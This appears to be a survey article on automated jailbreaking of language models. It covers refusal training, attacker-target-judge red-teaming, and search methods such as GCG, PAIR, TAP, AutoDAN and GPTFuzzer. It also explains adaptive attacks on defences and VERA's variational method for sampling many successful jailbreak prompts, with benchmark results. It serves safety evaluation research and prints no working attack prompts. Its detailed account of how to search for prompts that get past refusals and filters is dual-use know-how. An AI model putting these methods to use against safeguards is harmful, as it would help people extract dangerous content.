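# Mapping a Language Model's Jailbreaks: Learning the Distribution of Successful Attacks

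## What is a jailbreak, and what would a full account of a model's jailbreaks contain?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, meaning that the attacker is an ordinary user typing into the system. People have found jailbreaks by hand since chatbots first refused requests, and since 2022 researchers have also built programs to find them. Most of these programs look for one working prompt at a time. A newer line of work tries to describe the whole set of prompts that work against a given model, including what kinds it contains, how common each kind is, and how much of the set nobody has found yet.

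### How models learn to refuse

A language model trained only on internet text will continue almost any text, including a request for harmful instructions. Developers teach it to refuse through further training. In the basic method, which *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines, they train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. The model learns to refuse when it detects certain cues in the wording. Some of those cues are harmless in themselves, so the model also starts refusing innocent requests that share them.

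*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's two-stage training procedure. The model first learns to imitate examples in which a chain of reasoning consults a written safety policy and leads to an answer. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers many prompts, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. In the older version, the score depended on whether the model had correctly refused, so it separated acceptable prompts from unacceptable ones rather than safe answers from unsafe ones. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical figures about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. OpenAI's o3 model answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

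For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A clear violation of policy earns nothing however helpful it is, and a mild violation lowers the reward less than a severe one. Failures became less severe but did not disappear. Other training methods have not eliminated them either. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training refusal on three open models. No method produced refusal that was spread across many internal components, preserved general ability and remained easy to correct, and the paper warns against treating any of the three as a reliable defence.

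NIST gives two explanations for why some prompts get through. In the first, the attacker makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse, for instance by assigning the model a role. In the second, the attacker puts the request in a form that the model learned to read during general training but that its safety training didn't cover, such as an encoding or a rarely used language. In both cases, safety training covers only a small fraction of the prompts the model can interpret, so there is little reason to expect a single flaw that a developer could find and fix.

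### Red teaming with an attacker, a target and a judge

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it, to find its flaws before someone else does. Early red teaming of language models relied on people. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports a large, expensive effort by crowdworkers. The researchers knew the resulting collection of attacks was incomplete because their own informal attempts had found successful types of attack that it lacked.

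*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) automated the writing of attacks. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target model (the one under study) answers it, and a judge scores the answer as harmful or not. The judge may be a small trained classifier, a second language model, or for some harms a few lines of code. Given only a one-line instruction to list questions, the attacker model produced half a million of them for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. About 3.7% of the questions, 18,444 in total, drew offensive replies. Later methods keep the attacker, target and judge, and mostly differ in how the attacker uses the judge's scores.

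Attacks also differ in how much of the target model the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate how a small change to the prompt would shift the probability of a given response. With black-box access, the attacker can only send text through an interface and read the replies. Grey-box access falls in between. For example, the attacker may know the model's architecture but not its parameters. The loop of attacker, target and judge needs only black-box access, which is all an outsider gets to most commercial models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run white-box attacks on it, and prompts that work there sometimes work on closed models too. Commercial developers usually also filter the model's inputs and outputs, so an attack on the product has to get past those filters as well.

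### The set of successful prompts

A target model does not give one fixed answer to a prompt. It builds its response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), each time computing a probability for every token that could come next and then drawing one at random. The same prompt can therefore draw a refusal on Monday and compliance on Tuesday. Fix one behaviour, meaning one specific harmful request, and let H be the set of all responses that fulfil it. Lochab, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERA*, set the problem up in roughly these terms. Each prompt x then has a probability of success:

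p(x) = P(response is in H | prompt is x)

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats each attempt as the toss of a biased coin, with an unknown probability p of success. If an attacker sends the same prompt K times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which grows quickly with K. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate that a prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

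A model may comply with a harmful request without any attack if it is asked enough times. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which a model answered 50 harmful requests, with their wording unchanged, 100 times each. Single answers seldom complied, but manual inspection found at least one success for about 42% of the requests. Three automatic judges put that figure at 50%, 80% and 100%, so the set of successful prompts depends on the judge as well as the target model.

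What counts as a jailbreak also depends on the threshold for p(x). A model that samples its answers gives almost any response a tiny probability, so if p(x) only has to be above zero, nearly every prompt is a jailbreak. If p(x) has to reach one half, the set shrinks to prompts that an attacker can rely on. A full account would give p(x) for every prompt, so that readers could choose the threshold.

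No one can compile such an account by listing prompts, because there are too many. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible prompts of exactly 20 tokens. A machine that tested a billion a second would need about 3 × 10^83 years to try them all. Most of those prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly follow at each step, 10^20 prompts would remain, and testing them would take the same machine about 3,000 years. Many jailbreaks are also far longer than 20 tokens.

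Listing techniques instead of prompts still leaves a very long list, because techniques can be combined. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) catalogued 67 building blocks of attacks, such as personas, encodings and scripted follow-up messages. There were more than 10^8 valid combinations, of which the team tested 1,500.

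### Four questions in the word "vulnerability"

No study can measure the whole function p, so each study reports a summary of it. People use the word "vulnerability" for at least four different summaries.

One question is whether any prompt works. A single success settles this, and Chouldechova and colleagues note that much red teaming aims at this kind of existence proof. The answer has nearly always been yes. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested by the end of 2025, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the expert effort needed to find one differed by a factor of about 40 between two models released six months apart, and a yes-or-no answer leaves out that difference. A negative answer is also harder to establish. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues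 found no universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They report the result as a lower bound on what it would take to find one, since a failed search does not prove that none exists.

Counting the kinds of prompt that work requires a scheme for deciding when two prompts are of the same kind. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses one with four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. A larger number of successful prompts does not necessarily mean that a model has more kinds of weakness. Against Grok 4.5, Timm and colleagues found 63 universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations of their building blocks and 385 among 500 combinations put together by an experienced red-teamer. But the success rates of the two searches were strongly correlated across the two susceptible models and five domains of harm (rank correlation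 0.93), and the team concluded that the expert had made attacks on the same weak points more effective. Lochab and colleagues argue that red teaming should describe the breadth of a model's failures, which isolated successes do not reveal.

The same figures bear on how likely a given source of prompts is to hit a jailbreak. A source can be a crowd of users, a fixed list or an attacker model. If it produces prompt x with probability q(x), its chance of success on one try is the sum of q(x)p(x) over all prompts, and this depends on the source as much as on the target. For Grok 4.5 the random source produced a universal jailbreak 6.3% of the time and the expert 77%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 1.8% and 46%. (The same products q(x)p(x), rescaled to sum to one, give the distribution of prompts that succeed, or posterior, which some attacker models learn to imitate.)

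Attack success rate, the standard metric in this field, estimates this third quantity. It can mean either the share of attempts that the judge scores as harmful or the share of behaviours for which at least one attempt succeeds. If a test uses ten prompts for each of 100 behaviours, and 100 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 10%. The rate per behaviour could be 10%, if all the successes fall on ten behaviours, or 100%, if each behaviour gets one. This is one reason rates from different papers are hard to compare.

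An attacker can have a high success rate even if its attacks vary little. When Perez and colleagues trained their attacker model to provoke the chatbot, its questions drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of the questions contained the same word.

A full account would also record how severe each success is. Maple and colleagues define risk as the likelihood of a harmful outcome combined with the gravity of its consequences, and a success rate measures at most the likelihood. A response counted as a success may be a crude joke or a working recipe for a weapon. It may also be useless, because a model can stop refusing and still say nothing of value. AISI cautions that its own measure of compliance does not show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it.

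An invented example shows how the four differ. Two models, A and B, receive the same 1,000 prompts, 100 in each of ten styles. Each model gives 20 harmful responses, so both have an attack success rate of 2% per attempt. All of A's harmful responses come from role-play prompts. The same 20 prompts succeed every time they are sent, the other 980 never do, and the harmful responses are insults. B's harmful responses are spread evenly, two in each style. Every one of the 1,000 prompts has about a 2% chance of succeeding on each try, and the harmful responses are usable instructions for a serious crime.

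Some prompt works at least half the time against model A, but none does against model B. One kind of prompt works against A and ten kinds work against B, and the harm is hardly comparable. A's developer could fix most of the problem by training against role-play, but B's developer has no particular style to train against. An attacker who sends any one of the prompts to B 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

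### HarmBench and what came after it

Much of the literature takes its behaviours from one test set, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). They found at least nine incompatible ways of evaluating attacks in earlier papers and proposed a common one. They condensed the usage policies of four AI companies into a guide and wrote 510 behaviours, 400 of them text only and the rest involving images. The behaviours fall into seven categories, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. For each behaviour, an attack method supplies test prompts, the target model answers, and a judge (a version of Llama 2 trained for the purpose) decides whether each answer fulfils the behaviour. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts that succeed. *HarmBench* fixes the length of the answers at 512 tokens, because that setting alone could move the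 rates from older scoring methods by up to 30%.

The first large comparison tested 18 attack methods on 33 models. Every attack did badly on at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Within a model family, size made no difference to how vulnerable a model was.

Two of HarmBench's conventions matter for the four questions. First, the target model always picks its most probable next token, so p(x) becomes either 0 or 1 and the benchmark misses failures that would appear only on, say, the fiftieth try. Second, the judge counts a clear attempt at the behaviour as a success even if, for example, the code would not run. Mazeika and colleagues had a good reason for this, which was to separate a model's safety from its competence, but it makes the score a poor measure of severity.

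HarmBench remains in use in late 2026. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) tests on its 400 text behaviours and on the 100 behaviours in JailbreakBench, a rival set with openly published attacks. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) uses 80 HarmBench behaviours and 50 from AdvBench, an older collection. Other test sets fix particular faults. StrongREJECT, for example, also scores how specific and convincing an answer is, so a response that doesn't refuse but offers nothing useful no longer counts as a full success.

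FAR.AI's leaderboard uses 360 requests, all about weapons or cyberattacks. It counts a response as a jailbreak only if the response is compliant, relevant and contains enough of the harmful content on a prepared checklist. In a check against human labels, the judge that applies these criteria wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, so the leaderboard probably undercounts jailbreaks.

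The benchmark by Maple and colleagues, published in October 2026 by the industry consortium MLCommons, tests eight open-weight models on 264 requests, first in plain form and then reworked with known attacks. The attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the larger models did better under attack, perhaps because the form of a jailbreak was enough to trigger a refusal, or because they could not interpret the reworked request. MLCommons keeps the attack prompts secret so that developers cannot train against them. The benchmark covers all eight categories in its scheme but not all seventeen mechanisms.

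## What does a search for one working prompt leave out?

Most of the automated attacks published since 2023 use per-prompt search, which runs a new optimisation for every prompt it produces. The early methods follow the target model's gradients, have a second language model rewrite the prompt, or evolve human-written templates.

### Three families of search

The gradient family starts with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a suffix, usually 20 tokens of gibberish. Zou and colleagues did not aim for one particular harmful answer, since a request has many possible answers. They aimed for a short opening in which the model agrees to the request and repeats it, because a model that has begun by agreeing tends to carry on. The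 quantity to minimise, called the loss, is

L(s) = −log P(opening | request followed by suffix s)

A low loss means that the model is likely to produce that opening word for word.

GCG lowers the loss by changing one token at a time. At each step, it uses the gradient to estimate roughly how replacing each token would change the loss, and shortlists replacements. It then tries a few hundred of these at random, computes the exact loss for each, and starts the next step from the best. After about 500 steps it returns a single suffix. Against the open model Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded on 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. Zou and colleagues also optimised one suffix on many requests and several open models at once. Suffixes made this way succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose parameters the team had never seen, but only 2.1% of the time on Claude.

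*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR, a method that uses the loop of attacker, target and judge to produce readable prompts without gradients. If an attempt fails, the attacker model reads the prompt, the answer and the score, and writes a new version. PAIR runs 30 of these conversations for each behaviour, each at most three prompts long, so it needs at most 90 queries, compared with about 256,000 for GCG. It found a jailbreak for 88% of 100 behaviours on Vicuna-13B and 48% on GPT-4, but only 4% on Llama 2 and none on Claude 2. These figures are probably too low, because the judge had missed 47% of real jailbreaks in a check against human labels.

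*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAP, which turns PAIR's single line of revisions into a tree. The attacker model writes several variations at each step, and an evaluator model prunes the unpromising ones before they reach the target. On GPT-4, TAP succeeded for 90% of behaviours with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for the best earlier method. Removing the branching cut TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 84% to 48%, while removing the pruning mainly raised the number of queries.

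The evolutionary methods start from jailbreaks that people had shared online. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has a language model reword one such template many times to make a starting population. It scores each version with the same loss as GCG, swaps sentences and words between the better ones, and repeats. The results read like ordinary prose, so they get past filters that catch GCG's gibberish by flagging improbable text.

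*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) borrows from fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it large numbers of altered inputs. It picks a template from a pool, has a language model alter it, inserts a harmful question and tests the result. It adds the altered template to the pool if it works and discards it otherwise.

### Adaptive attacks in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, developers routinely tested their defences against these methods, or against fixed lists of old jailbreaks, and reported almost no successful attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed that such results were weak evidence of robustness. They took 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection (text planted in material the model reads, to divert it from the user's task). For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work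 and tuned it to that defence, with no tight limit on computing. Their options were gradients, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model proposes changes to the attack, and human attackers. Success rates passed 90% for most of the defences. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, a fixed set of attacks had succeeded 2% of the time, while a search adapted to the defence succeeded 96% of the time.

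Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods still unreliable on language models and recommend attacks that work directly on text. *Claudini* (2026) later got better results from gradient methods by having coding agents design the algorithms. The agents received a library of more than 30 published attacks, most of them descendants of GCG, and spent 100 rounds writing and testing new ones to improve on them. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best of the older attacks got past it 47.5% of the time and the best agent-written one 80%. The agents mostly recombined and tuned parts of existing methods, and they did much worse when they started with only GCG instead of the whole library.

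Old attacks have also become quick to reproduce. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used agents to turn 30 jailbreak papers into working code, in an average of 28 minutes each. The success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, with no clear tendency to be higher or lower. A defence tested in 2026 therefore faces all of these old attacks as well as any built specifically for it. These searches are much stronger than GCG or PAIR, but their purpose is still to break a defence, and they list the different ways to break it at most as a by-product.

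### Why the winners are a poor sample

If a researcher ran one of these methods thousands of times and collected the prompts that worked, the collection would misrepresent the target model's failures for four reasons.

PAIR and TAP stop when the judge accepts a prompt, and AutoDAN stops when the model's replies no longer contain words from a list of typical refusals. GCG can run through all its steps, but it also returns only one suffix. Nobody can tell from the result whether the prompt was the only one of its kind or one of ten thousand. Stopping early also favours the prompts that are easiest to find. If a role-play prompt usually works on the second try, the search will hardly ever reach a different weakness that would have taken twenty tries.

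The search also returns to what has already worked. AutoDAN copies its best prompts unchanged into the next round and favours high scorers when it chooses parents for the rest. One of the rules that Yu and colleagues tried for picking a template gives each one the score

r + c√(2 ln N / (n + 1))

where r is the template's average reward so far, n is the number of times the search has picked it, N is the total number of rounds, and c sets the balance. The second term is there to give neglected templates a chance. Even so, Yu and colleagues warn that a template that succeeds early can keep winning, so that the search works through its descendants and neglects the rest of the pool. They designed a different selection rule to spread the choices more widely, but GPTFuzzer still adds only successful templates to its pool.

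The evolutionary methods start from templates, which tie them to weaknesses that people already know about. Liu and colleagues see this as an advantage because the template has already worked, and they advise staying close to it. Lochab and colleagues, whose method competes with these, point out that developers are most likely to have fixed such weaknesses. They also found that many of the starting templates in AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer could jailbreak Vicuna-7B without any editing, so some of the measured success is due to the people who wrote the templates.

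However, GPTFuzzer reached success rates above 90% against ChatGPT and Llama 2 even when it started only from templates that had failed, so a search can evidently get beyond the exact wording it was given. How far it gets is less clear, because GPTFuzzer's alterations mostly aim to keep the meaning similar. The other two families don't need a template that works. But PAIR's attacker model gets instructions built around three styles of persuasion, and Chao and colleagues found that the choice of style can greatly change the resulting jailbreaks.

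Finally, the cost recurs for every prompt. A thousand GCG suffixes, each from its own run, would take about 256 million queries. PAIR is far cheaper, at about ten queries per success on Vicuna, but the thousandth prompt still costs as much as the first. A researcher who wants to know how common each type of failure is needs a large sample, and per-prompt search makes large samples expensive. (Some later methods train an attacker model once and then draw prompts from it cheaply.)

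### The candidates that GCG throws away

The clearest measurement of what a search can leave out comes from GCG, which scores hundreds of suffixes at every step and keeps one. In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) asked what would happen if someone tried the discarded suffixes.

They took 30 harmful requests from AdvBench and ran GCG separately on each, drawing 256 candidate suffixes per step for 1,000 steps against Llama-2-7B-Chat and 500 steps against Vicuna-7B. They then sent every candidate to the target model and counted a response as harmful only if both a keyword check and a trained model classified it as harmful. They call this version augmented GCG, and later work writes it AugmentedGCG. The success rates below are shares of requests for which at least one suffix worked.

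| Target model | What the search keeps | Success rate | Working suffixes per jailbroken request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Lowest-loss suffix only | 20% | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | All candidates | 76.66% | 12,320.86 |
| Vicuna-7B | Lowest-loss suffix only | 93.33% | 1 |
| Vicuna-7B | All candidates | 100% | 46,204.66 |

On Llama 2, standard GCG reported success on 6 of the 30 requests, although its search had found working suffixes for 23. For 17 of those 23, it discarded the jailbreak and returned a failure. For jailbroken requests, about one in twenty of the candidates it drew worked on Llama 2, compared with more than a third on Vicuna.

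Liao and Sun repeated the test with suffixes meant to work on any request. They optimised the suffixes on 25 requests, tested them on the same 30 as before, and kept only the best suffix from each step to save memory. On Llama 2, the success rate rose from 23% to 83.33%, and each jailbroken request had an average of 129 working suffixes.

The explanation is that the loss, the negative log probability of the target phrase, is a sum of one term per token, and each term assumes that the model has already produced the tokens before it. Suppose the target opening has ten tokens. Suffix A gives the first token a probability of 5% and each of the other nine 99%, for a total loss of about 3.1. Suffix B gives the first token 60% and each of the others 70%, for a total of about 3.7. GCG would choose A because its loss is lower. But under A the model will most likely start with some other word, such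 as an apology, and then refuse, so the high probabilities of the later tokens don't help. The model is more likely to start by agreeing under B, despite the higher loss.

Liao and Sun saw this pattern in the low-loss suffixes that failed, where the first token had a far higher loss than the rest. *Don't Say No* (2024) also found that the suffix with the lowest loss was not the most successful one, and gives the same explanation. Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) conclude in *AmpleGCG-Plus* that a low loss is neither sufficient nor necessary for a jailbreak. A model can also comply after an opening quite different from the one GCG optimizes for.

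Liao and Sun did find, however, that suffixes with lower loss succeeded more often. Across the five attack algorithms that *Claudini* compares in detail, a lower average loss on new requests also always went with a higher success rate. The loss is therefore a reasonable way to steer a search or compare two algorithms, even though it is a bad way to choose one suffix out of 256,000.

Kumar and colleagues note that candidates from the same step differ from each other by a single token, so the 12,321 working suffixes do not represent 12,321 separate weaknesses. The judges also counted too many attacks as successes. When Kumar and colleagues filtered a larger set of these suffixes, the stricter HarmBench judge rejected about 1.6 million more pairs of request and suffix than the original judge did. The count is still good evidence that GCG discards successful attacks, though it is weak evidence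 of how many kinds there are.

By default, GCG also samples only one answer from the target model, at the end of the attack, which takes less than 0.01% of the attack's computing. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, ran GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and two other attacks on four open models and sampled many answers to the prompts. For the same amount of computing, this raised the share of behaviours with at least one harmful answer by up to 37 percentage points. They also found that many ways of optimising the prompt had little effect on how harmful the answers were.

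Later researchers changed the objective. *AdvPrefix* (2024) calls the fixed opening misspecified, roughly meaning that it rewards some wrong results, and overconstrained, because it also rules out some right ones. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) replaced the fixed opening with a score for how harmful the model's sampled answers are, which more than doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B. Liao and Sun instead used the discarded candidates to train a model that generates suffixes, and *SALSA* (2026) also trains a generator on suffixes found by optimisation.

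### What a single success can prove

None of this matters much for deciding whether a defence holds. A claim that a model is safe against jailbreaks covers every prompt, so one prompt that reliably works refutes it, even if that prompt came from an old template, took great effort to find or resembles a thousand others. Nasr and colleagues argue on these grounds that a defence which fails against any adaptive attack is not robust. They add that the strongest support a tester can give a defence is a serious but failed attempt to break it.

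Concentrating the effort also makes sense when successful prompts are rare. Suppose one in a billion of the prompts an attacker model writes would get past a well-defended system. Ten thousand independent samples would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including a success, so a survey of that size would almost certainly find none and make the system look safe. A search that learns from its near misses can do far better, if the judge or the target model provides a signal to guide it.

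The best-defended systems do seem to take persistence to jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the expert effort measured by the AI Security Institute (AISI) rose 40-fold, from 10 minutes to 7 hours. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Someone planning a serious crime needs one prompt that works and may be willing to spend days on it. For that threat, a broad sample of easy jailbreaks could be less informative than a single jailbreak that was hard to find.

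A failed search proves much less than a successful one. Nasr and colleagues gave the same set of cases to their automated search and to participants in a red-teaming competition. The search succeeded in 69% of the cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Anyone relying on the search alone would have judged nearly a third of the cases secure. This compares one program with the best efforts of more than 500 entrants, but a real attacker can also use what other people have found.

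Per-prompt search can therefore prove that a working prompt exists, but a failed search does not rule one out. It also cannot count the kinds of prompt that work, because it stops too early and stays too close to its starting point. Its success rate applies only to the prompts it generates, so PAIR's 88% on Vicuna-13B does not estimate how often ordinary users, or a different attacker, would hit a jailbreak. The worst answer a search finds is a lower bound on how harmful the model's answers can be. GCG's original loss does little to raise that bound, because it scores only the opening words of an answer.

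## How can a model learn the distribution of prompts that succeed?

A researcher who wants a sample of a model's jailbreaks, not just one, can train an attacker model to generate it. In June 2025 Lochab and colleagues published VERA, which does this with variational inference, a standard way of approximating a probability distribution that is too complicated to compute. VERA trains the attacker to approximate the posterior, which is the distribution of prompts an attacker would plausibly write, reweighted by how likely each one is to succeed.

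### The posterior, and what breadth costs

As before, p(x) is prompt x's chance of success for one fixed behaviour. Let π(x) be the prior, the probability that the attacker model writes x before any training. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(x | success) = π(x) p(x) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π(x) p(x) over all prompts, which is also the chance that the untrained attacker succeeds on a single try.

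Suppose the untrained attacker writes only three families of prompts, and all prompts within a family have the same chance of success.

| Family | Prior | Success rate | Prior × success rate | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.25 |
| Role-play | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.018 | 0.50 |
| Encoded text | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.25 |

Out of 1,000 prompts from this attacker, 36 would succeed on average: 9 plain requests, 18 role-plays and 9 encoded texts. Dividing each count by 36 gives the posterior. Plain requests rarely work, but the attacker writes so many of them that they account for a quarter of its successes.

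An attacker that sampled from the posterior would succeed on about 33% of its tries (0.25 × 0.01 + 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.90), while one that wrote only encoded text would succeed on 90%. Sampling more broadly necessarily lowers the success rate here, because the posterior includes prompts that succeed less often. A benchmark that ranks attackers by success rate per attempt will therefore put the narrow attacker first, even though it covers only one of the three families.

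The trade-off between success rate and breadth comes from prompts that work only some of the time. On HarmBench, where p(x) is always 0 or 1, the posterior is the prior with the failing prompts removed. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls this distribution the filtered model. A perfect sampler of it would succeed every time and still produce a wide range of prompts.

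A posterior also depends on its prior. If π described what ordinary users type, the posterior would show which jailbreaks they run into. In VERA, the prior is the open model Vicuna-7B with a written instruction to attack the target, and this instruction suggests about ten familiar styles of attack. The instruction probably has a large influence on which families are common in the prior, and therefore in the posterior. Lochab and colleagues present the method as independent of hand-written templates, and they found that its prompts share little wording with the instruction, but a prompt can follow a suggested style without copying a phrase.

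### The bound that VERA maximises

Nobody can add up Z over every possible prompt. VERA instead adjusts the attacker model so that the probability q(x) with which it writes each prompt comes close to the posterior. It measures the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ posterior) = E_q[log q(x) − log P(x | success)]

E_q means the average over prompts that the attacker writes. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Replacing the posterior with the formula from Bayes' rule gives

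KL(q ‖ posterior) = log Z − E_q[log p(x) + log π(x) − log q(x)]

The attacker's training has no effect on log Z, so the divergence shrinks exactly as much as the average on the right grows. And because a divergence is never negative, that average can never exceed log Z. Statisticians call Z the evidence, so the average is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It has three terms:

ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(x)] + E_q[log π(x)] − E_q[log q(x)]

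The first term is high when the attacker's prompts succeed. The second is high when the untrained model would be likely to write those prompts, which favours fluent, sensible text. The third is high when the attacker spreads its probability over many prompts.

With the numbers from the example, rounded and using natural logarithms, three attackers compare as follows.

| Attacker | Success per try | Success term | Plausibility term | Spread term | ELBO |
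|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.6% | −4.29 | −0.36 | 0.36 | −4.29 |
| Encoded text only | 90% | −0.11 | −4.61 | 0 | −4.71 |
| Posterior | 33% | −1.98 | −2.38 | 1.04 | −3.32 |

The posterior reaches the bound's highest possible value, log 0.036, or about −3.3. The attacker that writes only encoded text gets about −4.7. It does best on the success term, but its bound is lower because encoded text is rare under the prior and a single family adds nothing for spread. The untrained attacker has a higher bound than this one, although it succeeds 25 times less often.

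### A judge in place of the likelihood

To use the bound, an attacker needs log p(x), but an outsider can't calculate p(x) because that would require a list of every harmful response and the target model's probability for each. Lochab and colleagues instead send the prompt once, have a judge score the reply between 0 and 1, and use that score in place of p(x).

This substitution is crude, because a score for one reply is not the share of replies that would be harmful. If a prompt succeeds on one try in five, and a judge gives harmful replies 0.99 and refusals 0.01, the average score is 0.206, close to the true chance. But VERA averages the logarithms of the scores, which gives about −3.7, the same as for a prompt with a constant score of 0.025. The objective therefore undervalues prompts that work only sometimes. Lochab and colleagues drew ten replies to each prompt from Vicuna-7B and found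 that the scores had an average standard deviation of 0.107, whereas the prompt in the example would have about 0.39. Most of the prompts they checked evidently worked nearly every time or almost never, so the problem may have been small on that target.

The judge also keeps the objective finite. A prompt that never works has log p(x) = −∞, so the bound is −∞ for any attacker that could write such a prompt. Dymetman shows that this affects every ordinary language model, since they all give some probability to every text. VERA avoids the problem because a classifier's score is hardly ever exactly zero, but refused prompts then keep some probability in the distribution it aims for. Suppose that one in a thousand of the prior's prompts works and scores 1, and that the judge gives all the others 0.01. Working prompts then make up only about 9% of the distribution that maximises the bound. Against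 a well-defended target, the result could depend heavily on the tiny scores that the judge gives to refusals.

### Training by trial and error

VERA has only black-box access to the target model, so it can't follow gradients through it. It uses REINFORCE, an old reinforcement learning method that needs only a score for each attempt. Write f(x) for log p(x) + log π(x) − log q(x), the quantity inside the bound. The gradient of the bound with respect to the attacker's parameters is

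∇ELBO = E_q[f(x) ∇log q(x)]

The formula follows from the identity ∇q(x) = q(x) ∇log q(x). Since f contains log q(x), differentiating it adds another term, but that term averages to zero because the attacker's probabilities always sum to one. The right-hand side uses only the attacker's probabilities, the prior's probabilities and the judge's score, all of which are available.

In each round of training, the attacker writes 32 prompts and the judge scores each one. If any score passes a threshold, VERA stops and returns the best prompt. Otherwise, it calculates f for each prompt and adjusts the attacker's parameters to make prompts with a high f more probable relative to the rest. VERA runs at most ten rounds for each behaviour. Training changes only a small set of added parameters (LoRA), so switching them off recovers the prior.

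In the first round q equals π, so the plausibility and spread terms cancel and only the judge's score matters. In later rounds, the two terms penalize a prompt that the attacker has made much more probable than it was under the prior. Their sum is −KL(q ‖ π), the usual penalty in reinforcement learning for drifting from the starting model.

This procedure works poorly when the target model refuses everything. All 32 scores are then nearly the same, and the average of ∇log q(x) over many prompts is zero, so the update is mostly noise. Lochab and colleagues acknowledge this as an open problem for robust targets. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker describes one response to the same problem with very rare behaviours. A separate model proposes samples, which are used to compute a smoother reward, a lower bound called the propensity bound.

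### Results on HarmBench

Lochab and colleagues tested VERA on HarmBench's 400 text behaviours and eight target models. They used a validation classifier as the judge during training and HarmBench's larger classifier to score the final prompts. Each figure is the share of behaviours for which the returned prompt worked.

| Target | VERA | TAP-T | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.8% | 7.8% | 32.5% |
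| Llama-2-13B | 21.0% | 8.0% | 30.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 70.0% | 59.8% | 65.5% |
| Baichuan-2-7B | 64.8% | 58.5% | 61.5% |
| Orca-2-7B | 72.0% | 60.3% | 46.0% |
| R2D2 | 63.5% | 54.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.3% | 47.5% | not run |
| Gemini Pro | 48.5% | 31.2% | not run |
| Average | 50.5% | 40.9% | 40.2% |

VERA beat TAP-T, a variant of the tree search TAP that had the best average among the earlier methods, on every target. Its lead over GCG depends largely on R2D2, a version of the open model Zephyr-7B that its makers trained specifically to resist GCG. Without R2D2, the averages on the remaining five open models are 47.7% for VERA and 47.1% for GCG. This near tie is still a good result for VERA, which uses only the target's replies, whereas GCG uses its parameters.

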